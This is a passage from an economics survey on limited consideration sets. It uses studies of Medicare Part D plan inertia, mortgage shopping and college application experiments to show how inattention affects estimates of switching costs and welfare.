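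Predicting the effect of a change in choice sets is harder still. In the three-option example, A's 70% share meant that at most 30% of people rank it last. If everyone then considered all three options, A's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if everyone who picked A had missed an option they liked more and nobody else switched to A. It would be 100% if A was everyone's favourite and the 30% who didn't pick it had missed it. To forecast the effect of a reform like the one that gave English patients a choice of hospitals, researchers therefore need to know which options people had before it.

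## Explaining why people keep the same health plan

The effect of a health insurance reform can depend on why people keep their plans. Most members of Medicare Part D keep the same drug plan from year to year, although premiums, covered drugs and their own health change. Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017), in *The impact of consumer inattention on insurer pricing*, found that members in New Jersey spent an average of $437 more in 2009 than they would have in the cheapest plan for them.

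There are four main explanations for this inertia:

- Learning to use a new plan is a real cost. For example, a member may have to arrange new mail-order deliveries or find out which version of a drug the plan covers.
- Switching takes paperwork.
- Members do not look at other plans.
- Members have a lasting liking for their plan that the data do not explain, perhaps because its helpline is good.

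The explanations make different predictions. The table assumes that there are only two plans and that only one of the explanations is true.

| Explanation | Own premium rises | Rival's premium falls by the same amount | New members | Members whom someone else moves to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning cost | Some switch | As many switch | Choose on current prices and features | Most go back |
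| Paperwork | Some switch | As many switch | Choose on current prices and features | Most stay, unless the rival is much worse |
| Inattention | Some start looking, and some of those switch | Few notice | Choose on current prices and features | Most stay, even if the rival is much worse |
| Lasting liking | Some switch | As many switch | Favour the same plan as similar existing members | Most go back |

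No single column separates all four explanations, so researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### An employer that made everyone choose again

*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel 2013) uses the comparison in the third column. A large firm changed its health plans and required its employees to choose again. In later years, premiums changed, but employees stayed in their plan unless they chose another. If their tastes stayed the same, their required choices show what they would have wanted later, and any extra tendency to stay is inertia.

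Handel estimated this inertia at an average of $2,032 a year, meaning that a typical employee would stay unless another plan was better by about that much. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, a summary for general readers, Handel (2014) describes employees as losing more than $2,000 a year by not adjusting their choices.

The comparison makes a lasting liking for the plan an unlikely explanation, because that should also have affected the forced choices. It can't distinguish between the other three explanations, because an employee who never opened the list of plans and one who dreaded changing plans would both have stayed.

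### Members who look when their own plan gets worse

Ho and colleagues studied the first two columns, using records for up to 160,000 New Jersey members a year from 2006 to 2009. They looked for events that might prompt someone to reconsider their plan, such as an above-median rise in its premium, a loss of coverage or an unexpectedly expensive illness. Members who had none of these switched only 4% of the time, compared with 34% for those who had only a large premium rise and 50% for those who had both that and an expensive illness.

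The researchers found no evidence that members responded to changes in other plans' premiums, whether measured by the cheapest plan available, the cheapest plan from their own insurer or the average of the five cheapest plans. Of the four explanations, only inattention predicts this.

They then estimated a version of the default-specific model, in which members compare every plan once something prompts them to look. It implied that 33% to 45% of members looked each year. To avoid mistaking lasting tastes for inattention, they followed members from their first choice and allowed tastes for the three largest brands to vary.

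But the model doesn't include a switching cost. If some members looked at other plans and decided that changing was too much trouble, the model would attribute their choice to inattention or brand preference. It also makes the usual assumption that unrecorded prompts to look, such as a visit from a younger relative, are unrelated to taste.

Ho and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which Kling and colleagues told members which plans would save them the most money. This raised the share who switched plans from 17% to 28%. Information alone therefore reduced inertia, although most members still kept their plans.

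### Allowing for both inattention and switching costs

Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021), in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, estimated the effects of inattention and switching costs and concluded that both matter. Their method relies on two exclusion restrictions. The first is that a rise in a member's premium since last year may prompt the member to compare plans, but the only premiums that matter in the comparison are next year's. The second is that other plans' features affect which plan a member chooses but not whether they compare plans, because members don't know those features until they look.

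The researchers also used members who had no default plan, almost all of whom were new to the programme. These members had to choose, so their choices reveal their tastes without the effect of inertia. The researchers assume that these members have the same tastes as existing members with the same "acuity", their term for the ability and willingness to choose carefully.

Acuity matters because people who choose to look at their options are not typical. Existing members who switched overspent less than new members did. A researcher who assumed that everyone would choose as well as the switchers would overestimate the benefit of making everyone look.

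In the 2019 version of the paper, Heiss and colleagues estimated that 32% of members with a default looked at other plans. The median estimate was about 12% for the tenth of members with the lowest acuity and over 50% for the tenth with the highest. A $100 rise in the annual premium raised the probability of looking by 10.4 percentage points. A $100 rise in a member's costs from a change in the list of covered drugs raised it by only 0.9 points, and developing a condition that needed expensive drugs had no clear effect. Members seem to respond to the changes that are easiest to see, even when other changes cost them as much.

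The estimated switching cost depended heavily on the model. It was over $1,000 when the model attributed all inertia to switching costs, and about $660 when it allowed for inattention. When the cost could also vary with acuity, it was close to zero for the members with the highest acuity, but in the top quarter of costs it averaged more than $3,000, about three times the original estimate. That is hard to believe for changing a drug plan. Members with low acuity almost never switch, so there is little evidence about whether they face high costs or just aren't looking.

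### How the switching cost fell from $1,224 to $287

The application in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* uses unequal responses to premium changes instead of exclusion restrictions. It covers 79,286 members in 2008 and 2009. Each could choose from about 12 plans after the researchers dropped the smallest ones, and 93.7% kept their plan. Members' decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to other plans' premiums.

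Abaluck and Adams-Prassl compared an ordinary logit model with their hybrid model, in which members may not look at all, and those who do look may miss some plans. Both models give a member's existing plan some extra utility. Dividing this by the utility lost per dollar of premium gives the switching cost:

| | Full consideration | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra utility of the existing plan | 5.26 | 1.81 |
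| Utility lost per $100 of premium | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Switching cost | $1,224 | $287 |

The full-consideration figure is almost as large as the $1,254 that the average member spent on premiums and drugs in a year. Allowing for inattention lowered that figure because a smaller advantage for the existing plan was enough to explain why people stayed, and because members were estimated to care more about premiums than in the ordinary model.

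In the hybrid model, only 15% of members looked beyond their existing plan. Those who did considered about seven plans on average. A model in which they saw every plan would have overstated the switching cost.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the kind of exclusion restrictions that Heiss and colleagues used, and rejected them. For example, changes in a plan's features seemed to affect taste as well as attention. But models with and without the restrictions gave similar attention probabilities, so the finding of widespread inattention does not seem to depend on the restrictions.

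All three Medicare studies find that most members do not look at other plans, but their estimates of the share who do range from 15% to 45%. Differences between the samples may explain some of this range. Only about 6% of members switched in Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's data, compared with about 10% in Heiss and colleagues' and between 8% and 24%, depending on the year, in New Jersey. The size of the remaining switching cost is less certain, since one study assumes it is zero and the other two produce very different estimates.

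Abaluck and Adams-Prassl interpret the $287 as mainly the cost of learning a new plan. Their evidence comes from low-income members whom the government had moved to randomly chosen plans. When these members later lost their subsidy, a disproportionate number did the paperwork to return to their original plan, which they already knew how to use. This suggests that paperwork costs are small. They were no more likely to choose other plans from the same brand, so a lasting liking for the brand also seems unimportant, though they may still have liked something about the particular plan.

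### Moving people to cheaper plans automatically

The cause of inertia matters for a proposal by Handel and Kolstad called a "smart default", in which the insurance programme would automatically move members to a cheaper plan and let them switch back. If everyone considered every plan and kept their own only to avoid learning how to use a new one, everyone who was moved would switch back and the policy would have no effect. If members were inattentive, most would stay in the new plan, and they would save money but have to learn how to use the plan.

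Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used the hybrid model to simulate moving everyone to their cheapest plan. This would affect 89% of members, and 96% of those would stay in the new plan. The average gain across all members would be only $46 a year, because the average saving of $286 is about the same as the cost of learning a new plan. Moving only the 24% of members whose savings exceed that cost would raise the average gain to $114, or $479 for each person moved.

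These figures assume that the move does not make people look at other plans. But a letter announcing a new plan might make them look, and comparing plans takes effort. The table shows the average gain across all members under different assumptions.

| Chance that a moved member looks | Move everyone, looking is free | Move everyone, looking costs $200 | Move large savers only, looking is free | Move large savers only, looking costs $200 |
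|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | $46 | $29 | $114 | $111 |
| 25% | $39 | $12 | $109 | $102 |
| 50% | $18 | −$46 | $94 | $76 |
| 75% | −$3 | −$111 | $79 | $49 |
| 100% | −$25 | −$177 | $63 | $21 |

Moving everyone could therefore leave members worse off on average, while moving only those with large savings helps in every case shown.

The gains fall as more people look, even when looking is free. The researchers judged plans by total cost, protection against risk and quality rating. By that standard, members who looked tended to leave the cheapest plan for a worse one, probably because they gave much more weight to premiums than to the cost of their drugs. If they were instead responding to something valuable that the data omit, the simulation would understate the benefits of looking.

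### When the government chooses the plan

No one had tried a smart default for ordinary members when Abaluck and Adams-Prassl wrote, but Medicare already assigned many low-income members to plans at random. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) used these assignments in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* to study what people do when someone else chooses their plan, as in the last column of the first table.

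Only 16% of new low-income members rejected the plan they were assigned. After five years, just 45% had ever made an active choice.

The default also changed for existing members if their plan became slightly too expensive for the subsidy to cover in full. Medicare then moved them to a random plan that was free to them, unless they objected. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members whose plans were just above the subsidy limit with those just below it. Almost nobody below the limit changed plans, while 97% of those above it did, nearly all because they accepted the move. Members above the limit could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month. About 99% of those who accepted the move were still in the new plan two years later.

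This is strong evidence against both large learning costs and a strong liking for the old plan, since either should have made people pay a few dollars to stay. It also supports the simulation's prediction that most people would accept a smart default, although low-income members may behave differently from those in the simulation.

Paperwork doesn't seem to explain why people accepted their new plans. If it did, people whose new plan was bad for them should have been much more likely to leave it. The plans cost these members about the same but covered different drugs, so random assignment gave some people much less suitable plans than others. Members whose new plan was among the worst available for them cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those with better matches. Yet members with the worst match were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice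 than those with the best.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated that a fixed cost of choosing could explain this only if 3.4% of members had no cost at all, 92.4% had a cost above $1,040, and 4.2% were in between. If that were true, most people would either always choose for themselves or never do so. But among members who faced several reassignments because their plans had closed, 26.5% chose for themselves on some occasions and not on others. The researchers estimated that temporary influences accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in attention, and lasting differences between people for the rest.

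Their explanation is that people look at other plans when something draws their attention, regardless of how much is at stake. This would also explain the very large switching costs estimated in earlier studies, including Handel's.

Ho and colleagues and Heiss and colleagues did find that premium rises made members more likely to look at other plans. The results are compatible if people respond to a letter announcing a higher premium but not to a poor match between their plan and their prescriptions. Low-income members in fully subsidised plans pay no premium, so they rarely get such a letter.

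Inattention can harm people even when they accept their defaults. Random reassignment reduced drug spending by 6.4% on average, including spending on valuable drugs for chronic conditions. A default that accounted for each member's prescriptions might avoid much of this loss.

### How insurers might respond

An insurer can raise its premium without losing many members if they don't notice cheaper plans elsewhere. Average premiums in Ho and colleagues' data rose by 63% from 2006 to 2009, much faster than the cost of providing the plans. Insurers raised premiums more on plans with more existing members. Increases were smaller where enrolment was growing quickly, perhaps because insurers there had more new members to compete for.

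Ho and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone reviewed their plan options every year. Members would spend about $1,050 (24%) less over three years, because insurers would lower their premiums and members would choose cheaper plans. The government would save $1.3 billion, or about 1% of its spending on subsidies for these members.

The saving depends on how many members are already looking:

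| Share of members who look at first | Saving per member over three years if everyone looked |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2,544 |
| 40% | $1,064 |
| 60% | $496 |
| 80% | $190 |

With Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's estimate of 15%, the predicted saving would be even larger. But when 40% of members look, the simulation makes the simplifying assumption that every member cares 40% as much about premiums, rather than that 60% ignore them. It also leaves out insurers' incentive to start with low premiums and raise them once members have stopped looking. The prediction that more attention would lower premiums is therefore more reliable than the $1,050 figure.

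This simulation leaves out adverse selection, which Handel examined in his study of the employer. Suppose 50 healthy people who cost $2,000 each and 50 sick people who cost $8,000 each share a generous health plan, so the average cost is $5,000. If 40 of the healthy people notice that a basic plan would suit them better and leave, the average cost of those who remain rises to $7,000. The premium then has to rise too, which drives out more people. Handel found that reducing inertia would make this process substantially worse. Employees would make better choices at given premiums, but few would end up with generous coverage.

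Ho and colleagues assume that a plan's cost per member stays the same whoever joins, because Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members. This assumption rules out adverse selection, so whether more attention would help or harm members overall depends partly on how accurately those payments reflect people's health.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's estimates of $46 and $114 assume that insurers do not change their plans or premiums. If a smart default were introduced, an insurer could win thousands of members by offering the cheapest plan, and might cut the plan's quality to do so. The programme could guard against this by moving people only to plans with high quality ratings. At current premiums, this would slightly reduce the gains because those plans cost more.

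## Explaining why borrowers and students apply to so few places

About two-thirds of Americans who borrow to buy a home apply to just one lender, and many low-income students with excellent grades never apply to a selective college. The records show where these people applied, but not why they didn't apply anywhere else.

People who know of a lender or college should apply if:

chance of acceptance × gain from acceptance > cost of applying

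Suppose applying to a selective college costs $600 in fees, tests and time. One student would value a place at $10,000 but expects only a 5% chance of getting in, so applying is worth $500 to them. Another expects a 50% chance but would value a place at only $1,000, perhaps because they want to live near their family, so applying is also worth $500 to them. A third has never heard of the college. None of them applies. The first two would apply if it cost $400, so students' choices depend on the cost of applying as well as on their tastes, their expected chances of admission and whether they know about the college.

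Where people apply depends on their beliefs, which can be wrong or incomplete. The first student's true chance may be 50%, and the second may not know about financial aid that would make the place worth much more. In the dialysis study, clinics turned away patients who wanted a place. But borrowers and students who expect a refusal may never ask, so even a complete record of rejections would not include them.

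### How many lenders borrowers try

The National Survey of Mortgage Originations covers Americans with new mortgages. Of those who borrowed to buy a home in 2023, 42% had seriously considered only one lender or broker and 66% had applied to only one, down from 46% and 75% in 2013 (Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues, 2025, *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Public Use File*).

The answers are an imperfect record of people's choice sets. Only about 23% of the questionnaires produced usable responses, according to the May 2026 update of the *NSMO Technical Document* from FHFA, the US housing finance regulator. The survey weights the responses to correct for known differences, such as credit scores. Some answers are also hard to interpret, since more than half of the borrowers who had applied to five or more lenders said they had seriously considered four or fewer.

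Among home buyers who applied to more than one lender in 2023, 87% did so because they wanted better terms, 30% because they were worried about qualifying and 17% because they had already been rejected. So about 10% of all buyers in the survey applied to more than one lender at least partly because they were worried about qualifying. But the survey has no question about why borrowers applied to only one lender, and it leaves out people who never got a mortgage.

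National Mortgage Professional's *A Third Of Homebuyers Don't 'Shop Around' For A Mortgage* reports on a Fannie Mae survey in which 36% of people who bought homes in 2021 said they got only one mortgage quote. Asked why, 39% of these buyers said they felt most comfortable with that lender, and 29% said they were satisfied with the quote. Comfort may reflect a real taste for a familiar lender, or unease about approaching an unfamiliar one. Satisfaction with a quote depends on what people think other lenders would charge.

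In the survey data used in *No Shopping in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Alexandrov and Koulayev, 2016), about 60% of borrowers believed that lenders would offer them roughly the same rates and fees. These borrowers may know of many lenders but see nothing to gain from contacting a second one.

### How much rates vary

Alexandrov and Koulayev's preliminary results suggest that this belief is wrong. They compared the posted rates of about 30 lenders and found an average gap of half a percentage point between the cheapest and the most expensive. Of 221,000 loans from these lenders, only 4% came from the cheapest one. Borrowers could have saved an average of $292 a year by using it.

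Posted rates can differ from what people pay. *Paying Too Much?* (Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo, 2024) therefore studied the rates that borrowers agreed with lenders between 2015 and 2019. It compared people with similar finances who took the same type of loan in the same market on the same day, with the same upfront charges. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of their rates was 0.55 percentage points, worth about $6,250 upfront on a $250,000 loan.

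Bhutta and colleagues also calculated how much a borrower could expect to save by getting one more quote. Suppose five lenders offer 6.0%, 6.2%, 6.4%, 6.6% and 6.8%, and a borrower has accepted 6.6%. A quote from one of the other four, picked at random, would save 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0 percentage points, an average of 0.3. Using 67,537 loans and the rates lenders could have offered, they found an average expected saving of 0.28 points for Federal Housing Administration (FHA) loans, which the government insures and which tend to go to people with lower incomes. The average was only 0.04 points for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the main government-backed programmes and tend to go to people with high incomes.

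Woodward and Hall (2012), in *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort*, estimated the value of shopping around from the fees that mortgage brokers received on FHA loans in 2001. They assumed that each borrower had asked two brokers to undercut each other until one dropped out. The winner's fee then equals the loser's cost, so they could infer brokers' costs from the fees and calculate how much a third broker would have saved the borrower. The median saving on a $100,000 loan would have been $981. Woodward and Hall did not believe that people would knowingly give up so much to avoid talking to another broker, so they concluded that borrowers were confused.

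That conclusion depends on how unpleasant people find talking to brokers. Woodward and Hall's second result is more direct evidence of confusion. Borrowers could pay the broker in cash, or accept a higher interest rate, for which the lender paid the broker a commission. Those who did both paid about twice as much in total as similar borrowers who paid no cash. They seem to have misunderstood the price of the loan they were offered, and adding brokers to their choice sets might not have solved that problem.

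### Other reasons for unequal rates

Some borrowers may know about a cheaper lender and still prefer a more expensive one, so differences in rates between similar people do not prove that any of them overlooked a cheaper lender. In the 2023 survey, 79% of home buyers said a lender's reputation was important to their choice, and 53% said the same of an existing banking relationship. However, Bhutta and colleagues found no sign in the survey data that people who paid more got better service.

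Borrowers may also consider the same lenders but bargain differently. Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the lender, the branch and the loan officer, and almost half of the variation in rates remained. Even a perfect list of the lenders each borrower considered would not explain why two customers of the same loan officer paid different rates for the same loan.

Some borrowers may leave the search to someone else. Houde (2016), discussing Alexandrov and Koulayev's *No Shopping in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, suggested that people who think all lenders charge the same may be relying on a well-informed estate agent. This seems plausible for many buyers, since 59% of those in the 2023 survey said a recommendation from an estate agent or builder was important. The agent's knowledge and incentives then help determine the borrower's choice set.

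### Borrowers who expect a rejection

A borrower may also accept a high rate because other lenders might refuse the application. Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024), in *Searching for Approval*, model borrowers who contact lenders one at a time. Each lender quotes a rate, and the borrower either applies or moves on. The lender then examines the application more closely and may reject it. The borrower accepts any rate up to a limit at which contacting one more lender would be just worth the cost:

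cost of contacting a lender = chance of approval × average saving compared with the limit

A lender that charges more than the limit counts as a saving of zero in the average. Suppose rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 4% and 5%, and the cost of contacting a lender is measured in percentage points of interest. The formula gives these results for three borrowers.

| Borrower | Cost per lender | Chance of approval | Highest rate accepted | Lenders contacted, on average | Average rate paid |
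|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.08 | 100% | 4.40% | 2.5 | 4.20% |
| Ben | 0.16 | 100% | 4.57% | 1.8 | 4.28% |
| Cal | 0.08 | 50% | 4.57% | 3.5 | 4.28% |

Ben and Cal accept the same rates for different reasons. A researcher who saw only the rates and assumed that lenders approve everyone would conclude that Cal's cost of shopping is twice Ana's, although the two are equal.

Ana searches more than Ben and pays less, as standard search models predict. Cal searches more than Ana but also pays more, because some of Cal's searches follow rejections.

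Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.3 million American mortgages from 2001 to 2011. They measured search by counting how often lenders checked a borrower's credit record in the 45 days before the final application. Average interest rates fell as the number of checks rose from one to three, then increased with further checks. Borrowers with five checks were about 49% more likely to default in a given year than similar borrowers with one. In separate data on 3.3 million applications, lenders were less likely to approve applicants with more checks.

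Lenders might have charged frequent searchers more because of risks the researchers could not see. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at borrowers whom lenders almost never rejected (their average approval rate was 98.5%). About 60% still had more than one credit check, and those who searched more paid less. The model predicts this pattern when rejection is not a concern, so hidden risk is a less likely explanation for the pattern among other borrowers.

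Ignoring rejections can bias estimates of search costs in either direction. If lenders reject a quarter of applications, a researcher who uses only the rates people pay will overestimate search costs by a third. A researcher who also uses the number of credit checks will mistake rejected applicants for people who find shopping easy. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the second error would have halved the estimated search cost.

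With rejections included, the average cost of contacting another lender was still equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of interest, or about $30 a month on a typical loan. That seems high for a phone call and some forms, but the model assumes that borrowers know how widely rates vary. Someone who thinks every lender charges the same will stop after one quote, and this will appear in the model as a high search cost.

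Bhutta and colleagues accept that fear of rejection may explain some overpayment, but found that many well-qualified borrowers overpaid too. Government-backed agencies largely set the approval rules for most of the loans in the study, so a borrower approved by one lender could probably have got approval from another. Borrowers may not have known this, and an unfounded fear of rejection would discourage them from applying elsewhere just as much as a justified one.

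Bhutta and colleagues also found that borrowers got better deals, compared with the rates available, when market interest rates were high. This is harder to explain by fear of rejection, because high rates raise monthly payments and make it harder to qualify, so fear should have made people less choosy. The researchers suggest that people feel less need to shop around when rates are low, even though they could save just as much.

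In 2016, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, ran a randomised trial that encouraged prospective home buyers to shop around for a mortgage. The CFPB's *Know Before You Owe* reports that the extra shopping increased people's knowledge of the mortgage market and their confidence in dealing with it, but gives only suggestive evidence that it made their loans cheaper.

Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer, whose work Agarwal and colleagues cite, compared car loan borrowers just above and just below lenders' credit score cutoffs. Many lenders charge sharply higher rates below a cutoff, and the cutoffs differ between lenders, so someone just below one lender's cutoff has more to gain from trying another lender than someone just above it. People offered the higher rate were more likely to accept it in areas where searching was harder, and higher rates led people to spend less on cars. Risk and fear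 of rejection should be similar on both sides of a cutoff, so these results point more directly to the difficulty of searching. However, areas where searching is hard may differ in other ways too.

### Strong students who apply to no selective college

Students "undermatch" when they attend a less selective college than their grades and test scores would allow. Hoxby and Avery (2013), in *The Missing "One-Offs"*, studied the applications behind this pattern. They defined high-achieving students as those with test scores in the top 10% and an average grade of at least A−, a group that makes up about 4% of American high school students. They defined low-income students as those from families in the bottom quarter of the income distribution. They estimated that at least 25,000 students a year were both high-achieving and low-income.

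They inferred where students applied from records of where students had sent their test scores. They found that 53% of the low-income high achievers followed an "income-typical" pattern, applying to at least one non-selective college but to none where the median score was within 15 percentiles of their own. Only 8% applied as counsellors recommend and as richer high achievers usually do, to a mixture of colleges that matched their scores and somewhat safer ones. The rest fit neither pattern. For example, a student might apply to a local non-selective college and to Harvard.

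Two findings suggest that many low-income high achievers were mistaken not to apply to selective colleges. With financial aid, those colleges would typically have cost them less than the ones they applied to, and low-income high achievers who did apply usually got in and graduated. A lack of information could explain the mistake. The income-typical students were no poorer than those who applied more ambitiously, but they had fewer high-achieving classmates and were less likely to meet a teacher who had attended a selective college.

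But students who apply may have better prospects than those with the same scores who don't, perhaps because they write better essays or have taken harder courses. Bastedo and Flaster (2014), in *Conceptual and Methodological Problems in Research on College Undermatch*, questioned whether researchers can predict who would get into selective colleges from the data they usually have, and whether attending a slightly more selective college always benefits a student. A student who stays near home to look after a relative may be making a good choice, even though it counts as undermatching in the data.

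### Mailing students information

In *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, Hoxby and Turner (2013) tested whether information would change students' applications. They sent randomly chosen students advice on applying, figures showing what colleges would cost after financial aid, and application fee waivers that required no paperwork. The mailing cost about $6 per student.

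The share of students who applied to a college whose students had similar scores to their own rose from about 55% to 67%, and the share who enrolled at one rose from about 29% to 34%. Reports of the experiment often give a larger figure, a 46% increase in enrolment. They divide the 5-point rise by the share of students who remembered the materials, 40%, which gives an increase of about 13 points on the base of 29%. This assumes that the mailing had no effect on students who did not remember it.

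The package changed several things at once. It could have introduced students to new colleges, corrected their beliefs about prices or saved them the trouble of requesting a fee waiver. Its success suggests that taste was not the only reason for the missing applications, but does not show which other reason mattered most.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, then tried a similar approach nationally. *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 785,000 low- and middle-income students whose test scores were in the top half. Some students also received text message reminders or fee waivers. Overall, the campaign did not change where students enrolled. It raised measures of college quality for Black and Hispanic students by 0.02 standard deviations, a very small effect.

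Both results could be right. The national trial included many students with lower scores, who may have had less to gain from applying to selective colleges. Information had also become easier to find, because federal law required colleges to put net price calculators on their websites from October 2011. Or students may have paid little attention to another mailing about college. The national campaign did not change enrolment, but this does not show that students already knew the information in it.

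### Guaranteeing the price

*Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested a stronger message. The University of Michigan wrote to high-achieving, low-income students in the state and promised them four years of free tuition if they were admitted, with no financial aid forms to fill in. The promise did not increase the grants they could expect, because they would typically have received as much aid by applying in the usual way.

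| | No guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the University of Michigan | 26% | 68% |
| Enrolled there | 12% | 27% |

The missing applicants had probably heard of the university, because it is one of the best-known institutions in the state. A settled dislike of it would not explain the result, since the letter did not change the courses or move the campus closer to home. If the missing applicants expected a rejection, at least some were wrong, because the letter raised enrolment by 15 percentage points.

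The remaining explanations are that students had overestimated the price, disliked not knowing what it would be, or wanted to avoid the aid forms. The letter may also have made students more confident of getting in, though it did not promise admission.

A later experiment helps to narrow these down. *The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) compared an unconditional offer of free tuition with one that required students to prove financial need. The unconditional offer again substantially raised applications and enrolment. The conditional offer had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment, although it also told students that they might pay no tuition. Knowing that free tuition was possible was therefore not enough to produce the larger response. The unconditional offer both gave students certainty and spared them the paperwork of proving need, and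 the comparison does not separate these two effects.

Without a guarantee, 74% of students did not apply. The guarantee raised the application rate by 42 percentage points, even though it left the expected price almost unchanged. A choice model that assumed full consideration and accurate beliefs about prices would predict little effect from the guarantee, and it would imply that the students who did not apply without one preferred other options.

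## Judging welfare when some options were never considered

The guarantee from the University of Michigan brought in many more applications, but counting applications doesn't show how much the students gained. Economists usually infer gains and losses from the tastes that people's choices reveal. This is harder when people may have missed some options, but how much harder depends on the question:

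- How much does a price change cost people?
- How much is it worth to make people aware of an option?
- Does moving people to another option make them better off?

If prices do not affect choice sets, we can use demand data to measure how a price change affects welfare without knowing which options people considered. But the welfare effect of making people aware of more options, or of moving them to different ones, depends on their tastes for options they may never have considered.

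### What a price rise costs

Economists often measure the cost of a price rise by its compensating variation, the payment that would make a person as well off as before. Someone who wasn't buying the good needs no payment, someone who keeps buying it needs the full increase, and someone who stops needs an amount in between.

Bhattacharya and Martin prove that if choice sets stay the same when prices and incomes change, demand alone determines how this payment varies across the population. Suppose the price of a single good rises from p to p + d, and people have income y. For any payment a from zero up to, but not including, d:

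share who need at most a = share who do not buy at price p + a and income y + a

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples, whose good only 40% of people consider, raises its price from $10 to $14. Income does not affect who buys, so the researcher needs only the sales at each price.

| Payment | Price to check | Share who buy at that price | Share who need no more than the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
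| $0 | $10 | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| $1 | $11 | 24.9% | 75.1% |
| $2 | $12 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| $3 | $13 | 15.1% | 84.9% |

The 10.8% who still buy at $14 need the full $4. The average payment is $0.80 per person, which is the area under the demand curve between $10 and $14.

The $2 payment shows why the rule works. If the good cost $12 and everyone had $2 more income, a person who bought nothing would have as much money as if the price had risen to $14 and they had received $2 and bought nothing. A person who bought the good would have as much left as when it cost $10. If they would choose to buy nothing, $2 is enough to compensate them for the price rise. If they would choose to buy, $2 is not enough, because after the real price rise they could get the good only by paying $14. Someone who has never heard of the good buys nothing, and the rule correctly counts them as losing nothing.

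The rule extends to several options. Bhattacharya and Martin illustrate it with the end of US tax credits for clean vehicles in September 2025. Suppose one car becomes $3,750 more expensive and another $7,500. To find out how many buyers would need at most $5,000 in compensation, the researcher looks at demand when the first car costs $3,750 more, the second costs $5,000 more and buyers have an extra $5,000. Everyone who does not choose the second car needs at most $5,000, so the researcher does not have to know which cars each buyer considered.

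The equivalent full-consideration model from the first section helps explain this. It replaces each missing option with one the person considers but would never choose. Bhattacharya and Martin show that it also gives every person the same compensating variation as the original model. For example, a commuter who has no bus and one who would never take the bus both lose nothing when the fare rises.

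Allen showed earlier that, in models where the measured and unmeasured parts of utility are added together, full and limited consideration imply the same average change in utility when prices change. Bhattacharya and Martin's theorem gives the whole distribution of losses in money and allows for the income effects that can make tests based on unequal price responses misleading.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that a researcher who assumed full consideration would value the shop's good at $1.82 per person instead of $1.05. That error came from using the logit formula to guess sales at prices far from $10. The same formula would put the cost of the price rise at $0.89 instead of $0.80. A researcher who had seen sales at all the relevant prices would get both values right. Applying the theorem therefore requires a lot of data on demand, including how it changes with income,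 and the variation in prices and incomes must be unrelated to tastes and choice sets.

Crawford and colleagues warned that a researcher who knows people's tastes but not their choice sets can often only place bounds on welfare. Bhattacharya and Martin avoid this problem by starting from demand, which already reflects both tastes and choice sets.

### When a higher price hides an option

Bhattacharya and Martin argue that choice sets are likely to be stable when people have a shortlist that takes effort to revise. For example, parents who have visited a few private schools may not visit others when fees go up. But online shoppers who filter out expensive products may stop seeing a product when its price rises.

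Suppose a free app starts charging $2. Nine-tenths of its users pay, and the rest no longer see it because they search only for free apps. If the app was worth $1 to each user who lost it, the average loss across all users is $1.90. If it was worth $500 to each of them, the average loss is $51.80. Sales are the same in both cases, so a researcher couldn't use them to tell which loss occurred, even knowing that exactly a tenth of users had stopped seeing the app. Bhattacharya and Martin use an example like this to show that the same demand can be consistent with arbitrarily large losses.

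Researchers can still bound the share of people who need more than a given amount, *a*, to compensate them for a price rise, as long as higher prices never add options to anyone's choice set. The share who need at most *a* is then no higher than the demand formula gives, and it is lower by at most the share of people who lose an option.

In the shop example, the formula gives 80% for a payment of $2. If up to 5% of people had stopped noticing the good as its price rose, the true share would be between 75% and 80%. If up to 10% had, it would be between 70.8% and 80%. The lower limit is 70.8% rather than 70% because 70.8% of people bought nothing at $10 and so lost nothing.

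If at most 10% of people lose an option when prices rise, at least 90% need no more than the largest price increase in compensation, but the others could need any amount. Surveys before and after the price rise can help estimate how many people lost an option. If the share of people considering one product falls by 3 percentage points and the share considering another falls by 4, between 4% and 7% of people have lost at least one.

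Patel compares price limits and differences in taste as explanations of the same choices. In the earlier example, a tenth of people stopped buying when the price rose from $10 to $12. They lost at most $2 each if they stopped because of taste, but $40 each if a price limit kept them from considering a product they valued at $50. Patel proves that in this two-option setting, price limits generally imply larger welfare effects than the standard model does.

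A higher price can also lead people to consider more options. A health plan member whose premium rises by $50 may start comparing plans and find an equally good one that costs $300 less than the old plan did before the increase. The price rise would then make that member better off, which neither the theorem nor the bounds allow for.

### What awareness is worth

Making everyone aware of the shop's good would be like introducing a new product to the 60% who have never heard of it. In the logit model, the average utility of the best option in a choice set is the logarithm of the sum of exp(V), apart from a constant that is the same for every set. That is ln(1), or zero, for someone who can only buy nothing, and ln(1 + e), or 1.31, for someone who also considers the good. If the 60% have the same tastes as everyone else, the average gain per person in the whole population is:

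0.6 × ln(1 + e) = 0.79 units of utility

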